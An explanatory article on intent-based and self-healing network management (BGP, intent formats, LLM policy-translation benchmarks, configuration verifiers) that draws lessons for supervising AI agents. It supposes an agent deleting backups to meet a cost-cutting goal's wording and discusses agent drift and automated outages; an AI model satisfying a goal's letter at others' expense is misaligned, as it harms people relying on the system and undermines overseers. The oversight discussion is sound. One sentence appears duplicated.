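# Intent-based and self-healing network management and its lessons for overseeing AI agents

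## How networks are run by automatic control loops

In intent-based network management, an operator states what a communication network should achieve, and software works out the settings, installs them and keeps checking the result. Self-healing is the part of this practice in which software detects, diagnoses and repairs faults without waiting for an engineer. Telephone companies, internet providers and cloud companies use both to varying degrees, and some have published detailed accounts of outages that their own automation caused or made worse. Those accounts now matter outside networking because companies are giving AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools) similar freedom to change things that people depend on.

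Intent-based and self-healing network management both rely on control loops, in which software measures a system, compares the measurement with a goal, acts, and measures again. A thermostat works in a similar way, but it reads only one temperature and controls one switch. A large network has thousands of devices, and the loop's commands often travel over the same network they change.

### Routers and routes

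Data crosses a network in packets, small units that each carry a destination address. A router, a device with several links, reads the address on each arriving packet, looks it up in a forwarding table and sends the packet out on the matching link. One table entry per address would be unmanageable, so routers use prefixes, which are blocks of addresses that share their leading digits. Routing means filling in the tables so that each router's local choice brings the packet closer to its destination.

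The internet is made up of autonomous systems, each a network under a single operator. They coordinate through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). According to the standard, *BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006), they use it mainly to tell each other which addresses they can reach and which autonomous systems lie along the way. A routing report sent to RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list on 5 December 2026 counted 1,089,146 routes and 79,972 autonomous systems for IPv4, the older of the internet's two address formats.

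That count comes from one router in Japan, and a router elsewhere would give a different one. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly review from the Asia-Pacific address registry, compared the tables of about a thousand routers and found that they differed by around 50,000 routes. Nobody holds an authoritative copy, so anyone who wants to know the state of internet routing has to piece it together from partial views.

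BGP itself is simple. A router announces to its neighbours which prefixes they can reach through it. A router that receives an announcement compares the new path with those its other neighbours have already announced for that prefix. If the new path is better, the router puts it in its forwarding table and announces it to its own neighbours, with itself as the next stop. When a neighbour withdraws a path, the router deletes it and, if it had been using that path, switches to the best remaining one and announces the change. If no path remains, the router sends its neighbours a withdrawal too, and the prefix disappears from one network after another.

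The BGP messages that networks use to announce and withdraw routes don't include a reason for the change. On 1 November 2025, the US Department of Agriculture's network withdrew 3,122 prefixes, and by the next day it was announcing 23 larger ones instead. APNIC describes this as a cleanup, but routers elsewhere would have processed the same withdrawals in the same way if a faulty script had sent them.

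BGP also does nothing to damp a flood of updates, and APNIC warns that it might well amplify one if many networks adopted unstable settings at once. A router that receives updates faster than it can process them may eventually drop some. Because BGP has no periodic refresh to repair the loss, the router can then go on advertising "ghost" routes to places that are no longer reachable, or send packets round in a loop, which clogs links and can set off further outages.

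### Planes, configuration and telemetry

Engineers divide a network's functions into planes. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual definitions. The data plane, also called the forwarding plane, forwards, drops or alters packets. The control plane, which includes BGP, decides where packets should go and writes those decisions into the forwarding tables. Operators use the management plane to monitor, configure and maintain the devices. The management plane can also set forwarding rules, but it does so rarely and in bulk, whereas the control plane makes small adjustments all the time.

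Configuration is the set of settings that determine what each device does, such as which links are active, which neighbours a router accepts routes from, and which traffic a firewall discards. Telemetry is the measurements that devices report about themselves. For a long time, these were counters that a central system collected at intervals. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how routers later began exporting summaries of individual traffic flows, which cut the delay in collecting data from minutes to seconds. Some newer equipment can record a timestamp and queue length in a packet at every hop. A control loop needs both configuration and telemetry because it acts by changing settings and uses measurements to check the result.

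The planes are less separate in practice than in theory. In most networks outside data centres, control and management traffic shares links with customer traffic. Eckert and Clemm (2026), in *AI for Autonomous Networking*, a working draft written for an internet standards group, point out that the routing protocols run over connectivity that exists only while those protocols work. A bad change can therefore cut off the connection needed to reverse it. Many data centres avoid this with out-of-band access, a second set of cables and switches used only for management, so that automation can still undo its own mistakes. Over longer distances, the second network often costs too much.

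### From manual commands to stated goals

At first, people ran networks by watching boards. AT&T opened a Network Control Center in New York in 1962, where staff could see the state of the main long-distance routes in one place and decide when to step in. Software first took over part of the monitoring, raising an alarm when a measurement crossed a threshold. In the 1970s, minicomputers began to collect and process traffic data. By around 1990, a common protocol, SNMP, let one management system query equipment from many manufacturers. Zhang and colleagues recount that NASA connected such queries to an expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules. Some of the rules had the program adjust network settings when it detected a problem.

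Operators also wrote scripts, which replay a fixed series of commands. This is open-loop automation, because the script does not adjust to the results of its commands. Policy-based management was more responsive. A policy is a rule with a trigger, a condition and an action, and a device or a central program applies it whenever the trigger occurs. Someone still has to foresee each situation and write a rule for it, and the rules multiplied as networks grew.

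IBM argued in 2001 that computing as a whole was reaching the limit of what skilled staff could manage. In response, two of its researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), proposed in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* systems that run themselves according to an administrator's goals. Each building block of such a system pairs a managed element, which is an ordinary resource such as a database or a printer, with software called an autonomic manager. The manager runs a loop in which it monitors the element, analyses the readings, plans a response and executes the plan. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge.

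Kephart and Chess illustrated this with an imagined upgrade to an accounting system. The system installs five new modules. Minutes later, its automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and it immediately returns to the old version. A diagnostic component then analyzes the log files and a map of module dependencies, infers that one of the three modules caused the problem, and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the code. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Automation would first gather information, then suggest actions, and only later make lower-level decisions, as the technology improved and people came to trust it.

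Software-defined networking supplied much of the technology for automatic control loops. Traditionally, each router ran its own control plane, and the network's overall behaviour emerged from the messages routers exchanged. Software-defined networking moves control decisions into a controller, a program that manages many devices through a standard interface. Stanford's Ethane project showed in 2007 that this could work in a company network, and Google later used central control to steer traffic at scale across its private long-distance network, B4. Central control made it possible for one program to adjust a whole network coherently, but also for one bug to affect all of it.

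Zhang and colleagues conclude from this history that the amount of automation in a network is a poor guide to how far anyone should trust it to make changes, because the abilities to observe, reason and act did not advance together. Observation was well ahead of the other two. Even quite sophisticated analytic tools often remained advisory, and the authority to change the network was held elsewhere.

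### The life cycle of an intent

Intent-based networking adds a stated goal at the top of the control loop. The usual reference is *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), published as RFC 9315, a consensus document from an internet research group and not a formal standard. It defines intent as a set of operational goals and outcomes for a network, stated declaratively, without specifying how to achieve them. In one example, the network should carry as much traffic as it can, even if service quality drops, unless quality falls 20% or more below its historical average. This intent defines the trade-off between traffic and quality but leaves the method open.

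Vendors use the word "intent" loosely, so the document also lists things that do not qualify. One is a policy, such as "When interface utilization exceeds a specific threshold, emit an alert." A policy specifies what to do and when, but not the engineer's purpose, so when two policies conflict, they provide no basis for choosing between them. Another is a service model, which is a structured description of something a customer receives, such as a private connection between two offices, with its parameters and the resources it uses. A controller can build the service from that description, but the logic for building and maintaining it has to come from elsewhere. With intent, the system is supposed to derive that logic and maintain the outcome by itself.

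Clemm and colleagues divide the work into fulfilment and assurance. Both apply to one of their example intents, that every private connection should always have path protection, meaning a standby route in case the main one fails.

Fulfilment starts with ingestion, in which the system obtains the goal from the operator. The document calls this "one touch but not one shot". The operator should not have to manage the later steps, but reaching a usable statement of the goal may take several rounds of questions, such as whether the standby route may run through the same cable duct as the main one, or whether the rule covers connections still being installed. Translation then turns the agreed statement into a course of action, here a pair of routes for each connection and the device settings that would create them. Orchestration carries out those changes across all the equipment involved.

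Assurance follows, because an intent stays in force until someone retracts it. Suppose a digger cuts a cable months later. Traffic moves to the standby routes and customers notice nothing. A monitor that checked only whether packets arrive would report a healthy network, but the affected connections now have no standby, which violates the intent. Detecting this requires a second step, compliance assessment, which compares the observed state with the recorded intent. The system can then compute new standby routes. If none exist, it has to alert the operator, who may need to relax the goal. Finally, it reports in terms that relate to the original request ("14 connections unprotected") rather than as a page of link statistics.

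A system that once met its intent can also gradually stop doing so, or do so less well, without any such event. The document's term for this is intent drift. Both the control plane and routine maintenance can cause it. During maintenance, for example, an engineer might move a main route into the duct that already holds its backup.

The life cycle thus contains two loops. In the inner loop, the intent-based system detects and corrects drift in the network without human involvement. In the outer loop, the operator reads the reports and changes the intent. The inner loop can keep enforcing a badly chosen goal indefinitely, because only the outer loop can change it.

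### Supervising an AI agent

An AI agent is usually a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, query databases or send messages. It chooses each step based on the results of the last. Network operators have begun to use such agents, though so far rarely to change configuration directly. The supervisor is the person or software that watches an agent and can restrict, correct or stop it.

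Suppose a company asks an agent to delete unused storage. The supervisor has to give instructions, including what counts as unused. Permissions determine which accounts the agent can reach and whether it can delete anything. A person or system has to monitor what the agent does. The supervisor may require approval before certain steps, such as deletions above a given size. Telecom operators have defined graded autonomy levels for how much a system may do without approval. If something goes wrong, correction may mean restoring the data, rewriting the instructions or halting the agent.

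Each of these has a counterpart in network management. The counterpart depends on which of two positions the agent occupies in the loop.

In the first comparison, the agent is like the network: somebody wants to keep it in line with a goal. The supervisor's instructions are the intent, the agent's activity logs are the telemetry, and wandering from the task over a long session is drift. In Kephart and Chess's terms, the agent is the managed element and the supervisor is the autonomic manager. The useful practices here are those of assurance.

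In the second comparison, the agent is like the automation that runs the network. It reads the state of another system, decides what to change and changes it. The company's storage is the managed element and the agent is the manager. The supervisor is like the engineers who decide what their automation may touch, how fast it may act and how to stop it.

Any working agent fits both descriptions, since it answers to something above it and acts on something below it. Autonomic computing allowed for this layering from the start. Kephart and Chess envisioned elements that manage their own resources while taking goals from others with authority over them. The two comparisons still need separate treatment because the evidence for them differs.

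The outages mainly concern the second. One clear example occurred on 20 February 2026 at Cloudflare, whose global network carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites. Some of its customers bring their own address prefixes, which Cloudflare announces through BGP. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a change to how the company managed those prefixes caused it to withdraw some of them by mistake. An automated cleanup task, introduced to replace a risky manual step, made the withdrawals. It was supposed to fetch only the prefixes awaiting deletion. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), a bug in the query made the server return all the prefixes instead, and the task began removing ones that customers were still using. Laravel (2026), a software company whose hosting service depended on those announcements,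 counted about three hours and 15 minutes of disruption, during which its servers were running but traffic could not reach them.

A month earlier, an automated routing-policy configuration error had made a Cloudflare router in Miami announce routes that it should not have. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) reports that this lasted 25 minutes. The leak drew in traffic from outside networks that had no part in the change, and some of that traffic was lost.

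In both cases the routers followed their configuration, and the fault lay in the software that issued it. That software had legitimate access and a reasonable task, so such incidents are informative about an agent with real permissions. They are much less informative about whether a supervisor could notice an agent drifting from its goal. Everyday assurance practice and outages in which the checks themselves missed something are better evidence on that question. The record is also skewed, because companies write up their serious failures but seldom the thousands of automated changes that went well. It is therefore more useful for learning how automation does damage than for estimating how often it does.

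The designers of these systems expected this kind of trouble. Kephart and Chess predicted that self-managing systems would greatly reduce human error but greatly magnify any mistake in the goals people gave them. They also predicted that such mistakes would be very hard to trace, because goals affect a system's behaviour only indirectly. Nearly twenty years later, Clemm and colleagues listed containing "error amplification" among the safeguards an intent-based system needs. They attributed the danger to combining more automation with instructions that leave more room for interpretation than device commands do.

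## Translating a stated goal into network configuration

Suppose a mobile operator wants emergency calls from a football stadium to get through quickly during Saturday's match. Base stations and routers only have settings for narrower things, such as which traffic leaves a queue first, how much radio capacity a class of users may take, and how many phones a cell admits. A person or a program has to translate the operator's goal into hundreds of values for these settings.

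The work has six steps. Software captures the goal from the operator, writes it in a structured form, refines it into narrower policies, looks for conflicts with goals already in force, confirms the result with the operator and compiles it into settings for each device. The order varies, and a conflict can send the whole thing back to the start. (Real networks already have standing rules for emergency calls. The stadium operator here wants more than those rules provide, and the figures in the example are invented.)

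### Capturing the goal

The operator types, "Give emergency calls at the stadium priority and low delay during the match." This request is ambiguous in several ways. "At the stadium" could mean only inside the turnstiles, or also the car parks and the railway station. "During the match" could mean the two hours of play or the six hours that the crowd is around. "Emergency calls" could mean only calls by spectators to the emergency number, or also calls by ambulance crews. The operator also hasn't specified how low the delay must be.

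Filling these gaps takes the rounds of questions that Clemm and colleagues expect. Later checks compare the network with the version the operator approves here, so none of them will catch a mistake in it.

The request also doesn't mention how much other traffic may suffer for the sake of these calls, and that will cause trouble below.

After a few questions, the operator decides that calls to the emergency number from the stadium and its approach roads between 13:00 and 19:00 should have a delay under 20 milliseconds in each direction across the operator's own network.

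### What a formal intent contains

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, defines a format for such goals in TS 28.312. The current European edition is ETSI's *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026). An intent consists of one or more expectations. Each expectation names an object and attaches targets and contexts to it. A target has a name, a condition and a value or range. A context has the same three parts, but it describes the circumstances in which the target applies.

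ETSI uses an example to show why a target should be kept separate from the circumstances in which it applies. An operator wants fewer than 2% of radio links to fail when the load is above 50%. If the operator wrote these as two bare conditions, software could treat the second as an instruction to push the load above 50%.

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, has a parallel model, the *Intent Common Model v3.6.0 (TR290)* (2024). It contains a mandatory vocabulary, and every intent manager must support at least one version of it. An annex to the 3GPP standard matches the main parts of the two models to each other.

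| Part of the intent | 3GPP's name | TM Forum's name | Stadium example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the goal applies to | Expectation object | Target | Radio service inside a polygon around the stadium and approach roads |
| What to achieve | Expectation targets | Properties of the expectation | Uplink delay under 20 ms, downlink delay under 20 ms |
| When and for whom | Expectation contexts | Context | Saturday 13:00 to 19:00, calls to the emergency number |
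| What the operator hears back | Intent report | Expectation reports | Measured delay every minute, and a notice when a target fails |

Both organisations set out to settle the meaning of terms, but "target" means the required value in one model and the thing that value applies to in the other.

Under a TM Forum rule quoted in a 3GPP discussion paper, the owner of an intent decides when and under what conditions to receive reports, and writes this into the intent itself. An intent also carries a priority. Software must be able to check from network data whether the goal is being met, so a goal such as "keep the fans happy" is excluded until someone says how to measure it.

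### Refining, checking and confirming

Several organisations may refine an intent in turn. A customer states an intent to a service provider, the provider states one to a network operator, and the operator states one to the equipment supplier's management software. In ETSI's examples, a customer asks for communication for a group of vehicles at a certain time, while a provider asks for a network service that supports 500 vehicles at once on a named highway. At the stadium, software might split the 20 milliseconds into 12 for the radio link and 8 for the wired network behind it. The radio part becomes a policy for every cell that covers the polygon ("when emergency traffic is waiting, send it first"), and the wired part becomes a similar policy for the queues in the routers.

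Two targets conflict if pursuing one worsens the result for the other. This can happen within one expectation, between expectations in the same intent or between separate intents. At the stadium, a broadcaster has already bought guaranteed upload capacity for its cameras, in the same cells and at the same hours. The management system compares the priorities of the two intents and recommends that someone change or delete the lower one. If the priorities are equal, it compares a second setting, which determines whether an intent may displace others. If that is equal too, it recommends changing or deleting the newer intent. If nobody has ranked the two, an emergency-call goal filed on Friday could therefore be dropped in favor of a camera contract filed in August.

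Before anything changes, the operator can ask whether the intent is feasible, or leave a value blank and ask for the best one the network can deliver. In ETSI's example of the second kind of request, the operator specifies a speed and a delay for users in a single cell and leaves the number of users blank, and the answer is five. An operator expecting hundreds of users would learn of the shortfall before changing the network.

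All of this is optional, though. If the request's purpose field is empty, the system treats the request as an order to proceed without negotiation, and a policy setting can turn off the feasibility check.

The last step is compilation, in which the supplier's software identifies the base stations involved, derives parameters for each one and installs them, ideally after a formal check of the finished configuration. ETSI deliberately leaves the internals of this step out of the standard, so two suppliers can turn the same stadium intent into quite different settings and both comply.

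### Meeting the wording and starving the crowd

Suppose one supplier's software takes the cautious approach of reserving 60% of the radio capacity in every stadium cell for emergency calls from 13:00 to 19:00 to keep their delay low. Their delay is 9 milliseconds, both targets are met, and the reports show "fulfilled" all afternoon.

Suppose one cell can carry 1,000 megabits per second and has 150 ordinary phones active. The reservation takes 600 megabits per second and leaves the phones 400, or about 2.7 each if they share equally. Ten emergency calls at 0.1 megabits per second each need only 1 megabit per second, so 599 of the reserved 600 are unused. Meanwhile, spectators can't open their tickets or find their friends. A steward who tries to summon a first-aider through an ordinary messaging app has to wait too, which is roughly the outcome the operator wanted to prevent.

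The intent permits this because it sets no requirement for the other users. The operator can rule it out by adding a second expectation that no more than 10% of all other phones in the same area and hours may fall below 5 megabits per second. The 3GPP vocabulary already has a target of this type. Reserving 60% of capacity puts all 150 phones below that speed. Reserving 10% gives each phone 6 megabits per second and still leaves the emergency calls a hundred times the capacity they need. The operator should also rank the two expectations so that emergency calls take priority if a crowded cell can't satisfy both.

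The same trap exists in energy saving. If an operator asks only for a 20% cut in consumption, ETSI points out, one solution may reduce coverage and another may reduce the number of users. Its sample energy intent therefore includes speed targets as well. In the matching sample report, energy consumption is 900 against a limit of 1,000, but 5G download speed reaches only 200 where the target was above 300, and the whole intent counts as unfulfilled. (The same report marks an upload target of "greater than 100" as fulfilled at exactly 100, so formal conditions are apparently open to loose reading too.)

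A constraint protects only the people it covers. If a hospital stands just outside the polygon, its patients and staff could lose service as phones move to neighbouring cells, and both expectations would still be met. The standard partly addresses this by allowing software to list several ways to fulfil an intent, with the expected side effects of each, and let the requester choose. But the software reports effects only on that requester's other intents, because customers aren't supposed to know about each other's. If the stadium's owner had filed the request, they would not learn that the emergency calls had cut into the broadcaster's capacity.

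Operators can also supply a utility function, a formula that scores each possible solution by a weighted combination of its results. This helps when no solution satisfies everybody, or when several do but some are clearly better. A utility function wouldn't by itself have protected the spectators' service, because a formula that contains only emergency-call delay gives that service no weight.

### How well language models translate

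Older systems used fixed templates or small models trained for one notation. Researchers have since tried general language models, which handle free phrasing better. NetConfEval, a benchmark from 2024, tested how well such models could map network specifications to structured rules. *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) reports that studies of this type mostly used closed models and often produced only abstract output that no controller could install.

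The paper's own design covers more of the steps from goal to configuration. A language model receives a prompt template with examples and writes a structured policy. Software checks the policy against a schema, which is a formal list of required fields and allowed values, and sends errors back to the model until the output passes. A second stage compares the policy with those already in force, tries to resolve any conflicts and refers the ones it can't resolve to the operator. The arrangement is sensible, but the paper is a doctoral research plan and gives no success rates.

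*NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) measured performance on both translation and conflict detection. In the translation test, models turned English requests into policies in a formal notation and were scored from 0 to 1 on how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer. GPT-4o scored 0.13 with instructions alone, 0.19 with a few worked examples and 0.57 when software retrieved relevant examples for each request. The baseline, an older neural network built for the task, scored 0.60. A version of GPT-4.1 with additional training on the task did best, but the paper gives its score as 0.86 in the results table and 0.67 in the text beside it. If the lower figure is correct, the gain over the baseline is modest.

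Word overlap is also a weak measure of whether a network would behave as intended. An output with "allow" where the reference has "deny" loses very little of its score if the rest matches. But a model with no prior exposure to the notation scores badly even if it interpreted the request correctly. The 0.13 is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o misunderstood the requests, and the 0.86 does not mean that 86% of the configurations were correct.

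The 0.13 is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o misunderstood the requests, and the 0.86 is not a rate of correct configurations.

The conflict test measured whether models could detect when a new request clashed with an existing policy. The benchmark has 2,224 samples from campus, company and long-distance networks, 437 of which contain a conflict. Models that received the network's details only as text in a prompt missed between 32% and 58% of the conflicts. The specially trained GPT-4.1 missed 57%, although it raised few false alarms. A random forest, a much older statistical method, missed 6% after training on labelled pairs. (The paper's abstract gives the language models' miss rate as 35–48%, but a later section gives that range for the older tools, so it is safer to rely on the results table.) The older methods are weaker on unfamiliar wording, though. One such system's score fell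 from about 0.85 to 0.55 when the service names and phrasing changed.

Zhang and colleagues trace many of the language models' misses to facts that the sentences don't contain. One policy blocks the dormitories, for example, and a new request admits a particular computer. The two clash only if that computer is in a dormitory. NetInspector therefore gives the model six lookup tools, covering such things as group membership, network paths and bandwidth limits, and accepts a verdict only after the model has looked something up. Results varied a lot by model:

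| Model | Conflicts missed, simple prompt | Conflicts missed, NetInspector | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, NetInspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 (39%) | 19 (4%) | 57 | 29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 133 (30%) | 53 (12%) | 5 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 146 (33%) | 66 (15%) | 11 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 (30%) | 84 (19%) | 83 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 (16%) | 116 (27%) | 573 | 83 |

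The paper's headline miss rate of about 3% is close to the best row and far from the others. Gemini missed more conflicts with the tools than without them, though without them it also raised 573 false alarms. These are small models from 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better. But the benchmark is synthetic, and the paper warns that miss rates are likely to be higher on real networks.

NetInspector took between 22 and 107 seconds to check a request against 100 standing policies, even though a filter first discarded about 90% of them. The filter skips any policy that has no named entity in common with the new request, so it looks likely to miss some real conflicts. In one of the paper's own cases, two flows with different endpoints conflict because they pass through the same device. The filter could also miss a conflict at the stadium, where emergency callers and camera crews share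 a cell but their policies may not name any of the same entities. NetInspector also compares policies two at a time, so it can miss ten reservations that each fit on a link but together exceed its capacity.

### Which errors get through

A schema check catches malformed output. Two sample files in ETSI's standard contain the condition "IS_ALL_OFF" where the other samples have "IS_ALL_OF", and software that enforced the vocabulary would reject both files. The same software would accept the wrong Saturday, or a delay of 200 milliseconds instead of 20, because those values are valid. Only an operator who reads the restated goal carefully is likely to notice these errors.

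A conflict check catches clashes with recorded goals if it can look up the relevant facts. It would not flag the 60% reservation if the spectators had no recorded intent for it to clash with. Someone has to think of the spectators beforehand, or see the damage in a simulation or on the day. Hossain and Aljoby leave open which properties a system can guarantee before deployment and which need evidence from the running network.

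### Writing instructions for AI agents

The company that asked an agent to delete unused storage could borrow most of this format. The object is the disks in the test account, the target is a monthly bill 20% lower, and the context is disks that nobody has read for 90 days. A constraint requires the agent to keep any disk that holds the only copy of a backup, and a priority puts keeping that disk ahead of lowering the bill when the two conflict. This takes a few minutes to write and rules out several bad readings. Without the constraint, backups would be attractive to delete because they are large and people seldom read them. Deleting them would satisfy the wording but could leave the company unable to recover from its next failure.

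Asking the agent to restate the goal helps only if the restatement adds information. The reply "I will delete these 212 disks, 40 of which contain backups" exposes the problem, as the answer "five" did for the cell, whereas "I will delete unused storage to reduce costs" confirms nothing.

Zhang and colleagues describe a language model that similarly accepted a request based on its wording, although it was giving a verdict and not acting as an agent. One policy guaranteed a group at least 40 megabits per second, and another capped the same group at 60. The model approved the pair because 40 is less than 60. But the link could carry only 50, so the cap had no effect and the group could use the whole link, leaving nothing for others. When given a tool to look up the capacity, the model flagged the problem. The rule in its prompt is crude, since it also rejects the same pair on a link of 100,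 where the cap would hold the group to 60. For a check on an agent that can delete things, though, rejecting too much is probably better than rejecting too little. A supervisor should likewise compare a proposed deletion with the actual inventory instead of judging it by the disk's name.

AI agents lack the small agreed vocabulary that networks have for stating goals. 3GPP ties many of its target names to specified measurements, so two suppliers can mean the same thing by "average download speed". Words used in instructions to agents, such as "unused", "tidy" and "finished", have no such definitions. A company can define "unused" as unread for 90 days, but it has to set definitions task by task, and another team may choose 30 days.

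The second is a compiler. Whatever method a supplier's software uses, it produces the stadium's settings before they take effect, so an engineer can inspect or reject them. An agent usually interprets its instructions as it works, based on what it has just found, so part of their meaning is still undecided when it starts. For routine jobs, a company can get closer to the network arrangement by giving the agent a deletion tool that accepts only a complete list of disks with a reason for each. Somebody can check the list before anything is deleted. That won't work for an open-ended job such as finding out why the bill went up, because nobody knows at the start which actions to list.

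## Checking a change before it is applied

Settings can be valid on every device and still break the network, because what happens to a packet depends on all the routers along its path. Engineers traditionally tested a change on a few connected devices in a lab, then applied it to the real network and rolled it back if it failed. A 2019 Microsoft talk at NANOG, a meeting of North American network operators, called this approach unacceptable for a company whose customers work around the clock.

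Operators now have two better options. They can have software calculate what the changed network would do with every possible packet, or they can rehearse the change on a large replica that runs the routers' real software.

### Treating packets as patterns

Ping and traceroute test a network by sending individual packets. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) introduced a way to test all packets together. The method ignores what the parts of a header mean and treats the header as a row of bits. A pattern such as `1***`, where an asterisk means "either value", describes a whole set of headers. The method models each router as a function that turns one set of headers into another, perhaps smaller or with some bits rewritten. The software follows traffic along a path by applying the routers' functions in order.

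The method is easiest to see with four-bit headers. Packets pass through router 1 and then router 2 on their way to a server. Router 1 forwards only headers that start with 1, and a filter on router 2 drops those that start with 10. The operator's rule is that no `10**` packet may reach the server. An engineer now proposes deleting the filter because nobody remembers what it is for. (Network managers told Kazemian and colleagues that they keep many old restrictions because they are afraid to remove them.)

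| Point on the path | With the filter | Filter deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the sender | `****` (16 headers) | `****` (16 headers) |
| After router 1 | `1***` (8) | `1***` (8) |
| After router 2, at the server | `11**` (4) | `1***` (8) |
| Forbidden headers that arrive | none | `10**` (4) |

To apply the filter, the software subtracts `10**` from `1***`. It intersects `1***` with everything outside `10**`, which is `0***` plus `*1**`. The first does not overlap `1***`, and the intersection with the second is `11**`.

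The last row of the table is also an intersection, between the headers that arrive and the forbidden ones. Two patterns overlap unless one has a 0 where the other has a 1. `11**` and `10**` differ in the second position, so with the filter in place the overlap is empty and the rule holds. Without the filter, `1***` and `10**` overlap in `10**`. The checker returns that pattern as a counterexample, so the engineer can see that headers 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011 would get through.

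Computers can do this very quickly. If the software stores 0 as 01, 1 as 10 and an asterisk as 11, it can compute an intersection with a single AND operation, which keeps a 1 only where both inputs have one. For example, `1***` becomes 10 11 11 11 and `10**` becomes 10 01 11 11. Their AND is 10 01 11 11, which is `10**`. If any pair comes out as 00, neither value is possible in that position, so the overlap is empty.

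Anyone could test 16 headers by hand, but real headers are much longer. Batfish, a checker described below, represents them with 261 yes-or-no variables, and the number of possible combinations has 79 digits. With patterns, the work depends mainly on how many rules the routers have and how those rules overlap, rather than on the number of possible packets.

The same method finds loops. The software sends `****` in at a port and checks whether any part of it comes back there. Kazemian and colleagues ran this test on a model of Stanford University's main network, whose routers held 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 filter rules. On a laptop, preparing the model took two and a half minutes and the test took about nine. The test found endless loops for packets to ten addresses. Two virtual networks on the same equipment each had their own protection against loops, but packets could pass from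 one to the other and back. Entries for addresses that the switches had learned from recent traffic were hiding the problem, which could have surfaced whenever those entries expired.

Another test simulated a typing error. Stanford's routers have a rule that discards packets for addresses the university owns but doesn't use. Typing /16 instead of /14 shrinks the rule to a quarter of its proper range, and some of those packets can then loop between Stanford and its internet provider. The test found the loop and traced it to the faulty line.

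### Predicting what routers will do

Header space analysis starts from the forwarding tables. In most networks, routers work these out by exchanging messages, so the tables for a new configuration don't exist until someone has installed it. *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*, a 2013 follow-up, points out that a controller with a view of the whole network makes it possible to check each proposed change before it is applied. Operators without such a controller need a way to predict the tables.

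*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) introduced Batfish, which predicts how a network will forward packets under a given configuration. Batfish reads every router's configuration file, and the operator specifies which links are up and which routes the neighbouring networks announce. It then simulates the routers' exchange of messages until their tables stop changing, and searches the tables for a packet that violates a rule. If it finds one, it simulates the packet's path and reports which routes and filter lines applied to it.

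Fogel and colleagues tried Batfish on two university networks whose operators knew of no faults. In one, somebody had misspelled the name of a filter meant to limit which addresses a department could announce. Because the misspelled filter was undefined, the router accepted every announcement, and the department could have diverted other departments' traffic to itself. Across both networks, Batfish reported 191 violations of three general consistency rules. The operators confirmed that 119 of them caused unwanted behaviour, and fixed 33. Some of the other fixes needed new cables, and the operators feared that some would break something else. Most of the unconfirmed violations were places where the operators had knowingly gone without a backup, or where Batfish's model had misrepresented how links shared equipment.

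The first version of Batfish took almost four hours to predict the tables for one of these networks. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes a rewrite that made this step about 1,500 times faster. On a data-centre network with 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes, the new version predicts the tables and answers 100 questions about reachability in five minutes on a laptop, which is fast enough to run on every change.

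### Covering every stable outcome

One run of Batfish covers one environment. A network with 40 links, each of which may be up or down, has over a trillion possible environments, even without counting the different routes its neighbours might announce.

Checking routes one at a time doesn't solve this, because routes interfere with each other. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three outside neighbours, N1, N2 and N3. Router R1 prefers routes through N2, then N1, then N3. Router R2 prefers N3, then N2, then N1. The operator wants R1 to use N1 when all three neighbours offer a route. A check of N1's route alone shows R1 using N1. Adding N2's route, which R2 passes along, makes R1 switch to N2 because R1 prefers that route. Adding N3's route makes R1 switch back to N1, because R2 now picks N3's route and stops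 passing on N2's.

Their tool, Minesweeper, encodes all of these interactions in one logical formula, N. Link failures, outside announcements and the contents of the packet appear in it as unknowns. Each way of filling in the unknowns that makes N true is a stable state, in which the routers have settled on their routes. Minesweeper then adds the opposite of the property P that the operator wants:

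N ∧ ¬P

A constraint solver, a general program for finding values that satisfy a formula, searches for a solution. Any solution describes a concrete failure, such as a particular packet going missing when a particular link is down. If the solver shows that no solution exists, P holds in every stable state.

Beckett and colleagues ran Minesweeper on 152 working networks from a large cloud provider, each with 2 to 25 routers. The checks took under 1.5 seconds per network and found 120 violations. The 67 most serious would have let an outside network hijack the addresses that engineers use to log in to the routers. Another 29 were differences between the filters of routers that should have matched, possibly caused by copying mistakes. In the remaining 24, which were mostly harmless, routers discarded traffic later than they could have. On artificial networks of up to 405 routers, the slowest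 checks took just under five minutes.

Because the formula describes only stable states, a network whose routers would never settle passes every test. N has no solution in that case, so N ∧ ¬P has none either. The formula also doesn't cover the seconds or minutes after a change when routers are still exchanging messages.

### Rehearsing on a replica

Batfish and Minesweeper depend on somebody's written description of how routers behave. Emulation avoids this by running the manufacturers' own router software on ordinary servers, with virtual links in place of cables. Engineers call such a replica a digital twin when they keep it matched to a real network. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) presented Microsoft's emulation system, which was built for networks as large as the company's own. The system was meant to catch faulty router software and unproven management tools as well as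 bad configuration.

Several teams later had to migrate more than 30 regions of the company's network. According to the NANOG talk, the company built a replica of about 5,000 routers. Engineers could run the whole written procedure on it step by step, then reset everything and try a different order. They could also train the other teams on it.

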